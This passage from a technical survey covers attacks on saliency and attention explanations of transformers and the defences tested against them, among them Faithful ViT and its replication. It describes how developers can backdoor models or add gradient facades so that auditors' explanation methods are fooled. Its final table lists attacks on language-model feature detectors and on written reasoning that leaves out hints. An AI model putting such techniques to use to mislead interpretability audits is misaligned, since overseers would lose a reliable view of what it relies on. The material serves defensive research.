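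All these remedies were tested against an attacker with full knowledge of the defended network, because the attack differentiated each trained model's own attributions. But the attack was short, and it evidently missed the worst case on the ResNet-50. After training at the high rate, random perturbations turned the gradient map more (0.15) than the attack did (0.10), whereas without any remedy the attack scored 0.61 and random perturbations 0.23. Measured by random perturbations, the ResNet improved only from 0.23 to 0.15. The transformer's result is better supported, since random perturbations gave 0.05 before the remedy and 0.01 after it, in both cases less than the attack.

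### The same remedies and attention maps

The difference view predicts that remedies for gradient maps will often fail on attention maps, and the results for attention rollout mostly bear this out. These are the sensitivities with ordinary softmax attention:

| Remedy | Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | STL10, ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
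| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Flat-minimum training | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Smoother units from the start | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Larger learning rate | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The two defences that worked best for gradient maps on Imagenette worked worst for attention maps. Attention flow also became less stable, going from 0.19 to 0.40 under the curvature penalty. Both defences made attention more peaked, and the entropy bound implies that peaked attention can change more.

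Adversarial training was the only remedy that made rollout steadier on all three datasets, and it also made gradient maps steadier on all three transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the improvement on Imagenette to a rise in average attention entropy to 5.27 nats, the value for perfectly uniform attention. Part of the added stability therefore comes from attention maps becoming even less selective. On CIFAR-10, the last layer's attention became slightly less stable, from 0.91 to 0.96, so the benefit doesn't extend to every kind of attention map.

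Replacing softmax with kernel attention lets some of the defences work on attention maps, but the model then can't use pretrained weights. For a transformer already in use, adversarial training is the best-supported defence for both kinds of map, though the evidence comes from models trained from scratch on small datasets.

### Averaging over methods and over noise

*A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* proposes averaging the heatmaps of several explanation methods, which needs no retraining. An attacker who changes one heatmap then changes only part of the average. Suppose four methods give the same heatmap, and an attack replaces one of the four with a heatmap orthogonal to it. If all the heatmaps are scaled to unit length, the average still has a cosine similarity of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95, with the original.

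This works only if the other three maps stay unchanged. An attacker who knows which methods are averaged can target them all by summing their losses. The paper reports that the average withstood such an attacker on the convolutional network VGG16. However, Noppel's backdoor fooled three methods at once, also on a convolutional network, though that attacker could retrain the model.

The closest evidence on transformers comes from Abdukhamidov and colleagues' detector, which caught most of AdViT's images by comparing two heatmaps, but the attacker did not know about the detector. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the sensitivities of different gradient methods were highly correlated on ViT-B/16, as were those of different attention methods. If the same images are fragile under every gradient method, averaging those methods will not protect them. Combining gradient and attention maps might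 work better because they depend on different properties of the network, but nobody seems to have tested this against a deliberate attack.

The other kind of averaging applies one explanation method to many noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the resulting scores, while Gan and colleagues, in *Is your explanation stable?*, apply a statistical test to each feature's median score. With ten noisy copies, for example, the true median has a 99.8 per cent probability of lying between the lowest and highest scores, whatever their distribution. This confidence interval measures the uncertainty from sampling the noise, but it does not account for an attacker who alters the input, because that moves the true median itself.

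How far an attacker can move the median score depends on the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker shifts the input by a distance of $\sigma$, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the old scores. This holds for any network, so in this respect the defence carries over fully to transformers. At a distance of $3\sigma$, the range includes nearly all the old scores, so the limit barely restricts the median.

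Experiments with SmoothGrad have had mixed results. In the medical attacks of Repetto and colleagues on convolutional networks, its maps kept more than twice the structural similarity of plain gradient maps. On BERT, it failed against Wang and colleagues' facade. The facade is a different threat because it is steep everywhere, not just at a few inputs, so averaging over nearby points can't remove it.

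### Faithful ViT

The only defence here that comes with a guarantee for a transformer's attention is Faithful ViT, by Hu and colleagues. It takes randomised smoothing, a standard way to protect the predictions of any classifier by adding noise, and combines it with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into images step by step. The transformer itself does not change:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel.
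2. Find the stage of the diffusion model that corresponds to this amount of noise, and run the model from there to remove it. At the default noise level of 8/255 of the full brightness range, this takes 45 steps.
3. Give the cleaned image to the transformer, and record the attention and the predicted class.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, then average the attention and count the predictions.

The noise masks small adversarial changes, and the diffusion model restores enough of the picture for the transformer to work normally. In Hu and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack was 99.5 per cent with both parts, 98.2 without the noise, 96.4 without the diffusion model and 92.1 with neither.

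The guarantee covers every altered image $x'$ within distance $R$ of the original $x$, measured over all pixel values together. For each such image, at least a share $\beta$ of the $k$ patches with the most attention must remain in the top $k$, and the predicted class must stay the same.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centred on $x$ and one on $x'$. Hu and colleagues measure how different two distributions are by their Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order $\alpha>1$. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are at most $R$ apart, it is at most

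$$\frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Later processing by the diffusion model and the transformer cannot increase this divergence, so the average attention maps of $x$ and $x'$ cannot differ by more than this either. The last step is to calculate the smallest divergence that could push enough patches out of the top $k$. If the noise keeps the divergence below that value, the ranking is safe.

### The conditions of the guarantee

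Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiments and checked the mathematics. They could not verify either of the two main theorems as printed. One needs only a strict inequality in place of "less than or equal to". The other has a more serious problem: where the proof needs the smallest divergence that would displace the top patches, Hu and colleagues compute the smallest that leaves them in place. Kurek and colleagues repaired this with a result from earlier work on certified explanations. Rearranged, the condition in their proof is

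$$R^2<\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\,\log\frac{1}{2k_0M+r}$$

Here $k_0$ is the number of patches that must leave the top $k$ before the guarantee fails. The set $S$ contains the $k_0$ weakest patches inside the top $k$ and the $k_0$ strongest outside it, and $r$ is the total attention on all the other patches. If $w_j$ is the attention on patch $j$, averaged over the noisy copies, then $M$ is the power mean of the weights in $S$ defined by $M^{1-\alpha}=\frac{1}{2k_0}\sum_{j\in S}w_j^{1-\alpha}$. It equals the ordinary mean if those weights are all the same and is lower otherwise. The condition for the predicted class has the same form, with class probabilities instead of attention and $k=k_0=1$, and both conditions must hold.

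Suppose an image has four patches with average attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the top two must stay the top two. With the best choice of $\alpha$, the guaranteed radius is about $0.14\sigma$. If the weights are 0.49, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.03, the radius grows to about $0.75\sigma$ because the gap between the second and third weights is much larger. If those two weights are equal, the radius is zero. Nearly uniform attention therefore gets almost no guarantee, even though the entropy bound limits how far it can move, because a tiny change can alter which patches are in the top two.

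The guaranteed radius is also very small compared with the distance real attacks move an image. For a confident prediction, where the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the predicted class is safe within about $1.25\sigma$. An attack that changes each of the 150,528 values in an image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 388 times 8/255. At the default noise level, $\sigma = 8/255$, that is about 300 times the guaranteed radius. Covering the attack would take noise with a standard deviation nearly ten times the full brightness range, and no diffusion model could recover the picture from that.

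The guarantee also applies to averages over all possible noise, which one can only estimate by repeating the procedure. Hu and colleagues give 100,000 repetitions as an example, which would take about nine hours for a single image at their figure of 0.32 seconds each. Any protection the method gave in the experiments is therefore an empirical result rather than a guaranteed one.

### What the replication found

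Kurek and colleagues attacked the model's predictions on ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and measured how well the heatmaps matched the outlines of the objects. They used two noisy copies of each image. The table gives the share of correctly marked pixels.

| Heatmap | ViT, no attack | ViT, attack | ViT, attack and defence | DeiT, attack | DeiT, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
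| Raw attention | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

For the method of Chefer and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues also used, the defence recovered about half of the loss the attack caused on ViT, and it helped even more on DeiT. This confirms the original claim in its main setting. The results contradict the claim that the defence improves any explanation method, because on DeiT it gave no gain for rollout or relevance propagation and made raw attention worse. Kurek and colleagues suspect that methods without gradients benefit less, although rollout uses no gradients and improved on ViT.

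The scores for clean images also change how to interpret the original comparison, because a method's rank under attack reflects how well it locates objects without an attack more than how well it resists one. Hu and colleagues ranked relevance propagation second of five methods under attack on ViT. In the replication it came fourth, but its score was already low before the attack and hardly changed. Grad-CAM's score even rose slightly.

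Kurek and colleagues could not reproduce many of the figures reported by Hu and colleagues. Across all three models and all three datasets, the original heatmap scores rise by exactly 0.02 from one explanation method to the next, and the defence adds exactly 0.03, with only two exceptions. Measurements are seldom this regular, and Kurek and colleagues could not explain the pattern. Hu and colleagues told them that the public code was out of date but did not supply the current version. The replication is therefore the better guide to the size of the effect.

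Hu and colleagues call their method fast, but in the replication by Kurek and colleagues, processing 4,276 images with ViT and the method of Chefer and colleagues took 56 minutes without the defence and about ten hours with it. Kurek and colleagues also object to the name, since the definition requires only stability, and would call the result a robust ViT.

Hu and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier itself, as an attacker who knows the defence would. They changed the prediction for 23 per cent of images at 1.5 times the radius they had calculated, and for 64 per cent at twice that radius. But their attack aimed to produce a wrong class, not a misleading heatmap. In the replication, the noise and diffusion model were applied after the attack, so the attacker apparently did not account for them. A proper test would average the gradient of the heatmap over many noisy copies of the image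 and backpropagate it through the diffusion model. This would take a lot of computation, as the defence itself does.

### Robust training for text

Defences that use noise or diffusion models suit images, because a slightly altered pixel is still valid input. For text, the defender has to train on the word replacements an attacker would use. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard did this for biomedical texts in *DARE* (2023). They found that ordinarily trained classifiers were as vulnerable on these texts as in other domains. This is a concern because a doctor may rely on the highlighted words.

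They compared two remedies. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to predict correctly on altered texts, and any benefit to the explanations is a side effect. Their other method, FAR, which they had first developed for images, targets the explanation directly. During training it looks for the nearby input whose attribution $A$ differs most from the original's, and penalises the difference:

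$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\max_{\tilde s\in N(s)}d\bigl(A(\tilde s),A(s)\bigr)$$

Both remedies made attributions significantly more robust on three biomedical datasets, and FAR worked best. This makes sense because only FAR penalises a classifier for relying on different words in an altered text even when its prediction stays the same.

FAR may penalise changes in attribution that it should allow. If a replacement word changes the meaning, a faithful attribution should change too, but FAR trains the model to mask that change or to stop reacting to the new word. Most automatically chosen synonyms are not true synonyms, so the problem is probably common. A deletion test on the trained models would show whether the steadier attributions still match what the models rely on.

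Text attacks of this kind are fairly easy to rerun against a defended model. The language-model-based attack by Ivankay and colleagues needs only the defended model's predictions and attributions, so a defence that just spoils the gradients can't misdirect its search. But the attack tries only a few candidates for each word, so a model that resists it may still be vulnerable to a longer search or a different source of candidates.

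Adversarial training of attention shifts the attention scores in whatever direction most increases the classification error, and trains the model to predict correctly anyway. Kitada and Iyatomi found that this brought attention in recurrent networks closer to gradient-based importance. Their finding is evidence about what the attention weights mean, but it does not show whether an attacker can change them by changing words. Nor do the results on recurrent networks show that the defence carries over to transformers. A recurrent classifier has one set of scores to perturb, while a transformer has many heads in every layer, and perturbing all of them at once may have very different effects from perturbing only the last layer.

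### Attacks without a tested defence

Several attacks on transformers have no defence that anyone seems to have tested against them. The obstacles differ.

| Attack | Transformers affected | Why existing defences fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping attention off chosen words | BERT | The developer controls the training and will not apply a remedy |
| A facade that dominates the gradients | BERT | SmoothGrad fails; integrated gradients help but weaken when the developer also retrains BERT |
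| Backdoors in explanations | Vision transformers, in preliminary tests | A known defence relies on batch normalisation, which most transformers lack |
| X-Shift | CLIP | Training for a stable label places no limit on the patch vectors behind the heatmap |
| A-SAGE | Vision transformers | Smoothing and robust training are plausible remedies, but untested on AttnLRP heatmaps |
| One-token attacks on features | Gemma 2, Llama 3 | Sturdier autoencoders have faced paraphrases and unfamiliar data, but not the attacker's search |
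| Hints that written reasons omit | Large language models | A written reason has no formula to smooth or regularise |

X-Shift looks like the easiest of these attacks to defend against. Malik and Naseer found that large-scale adversarial training of the image network makes multimodal models' answers more robust, and the results for rollout suggest that such training can also make a transformer's internal maps more stable. Running X-Shift on an adversarially trained CLIP model would test this with existing methods. However, ordinary adversarial training protects the image's overall embedding, so the training may need an extra loss term for the patches.

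Dishonest developers are harder to stop, because defences applied during training only work if the developer chooses to use them. An auditor's best option may be to keep the choice of explanation method secret. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and facade models that manipulated BERT's gradient maps mostly failed against integrated gradients. But a developer can target several methods at once, as Noppel's backdoor did on a convolutional network. It is still unknown how many methods a large transformer could be trained to fool together.
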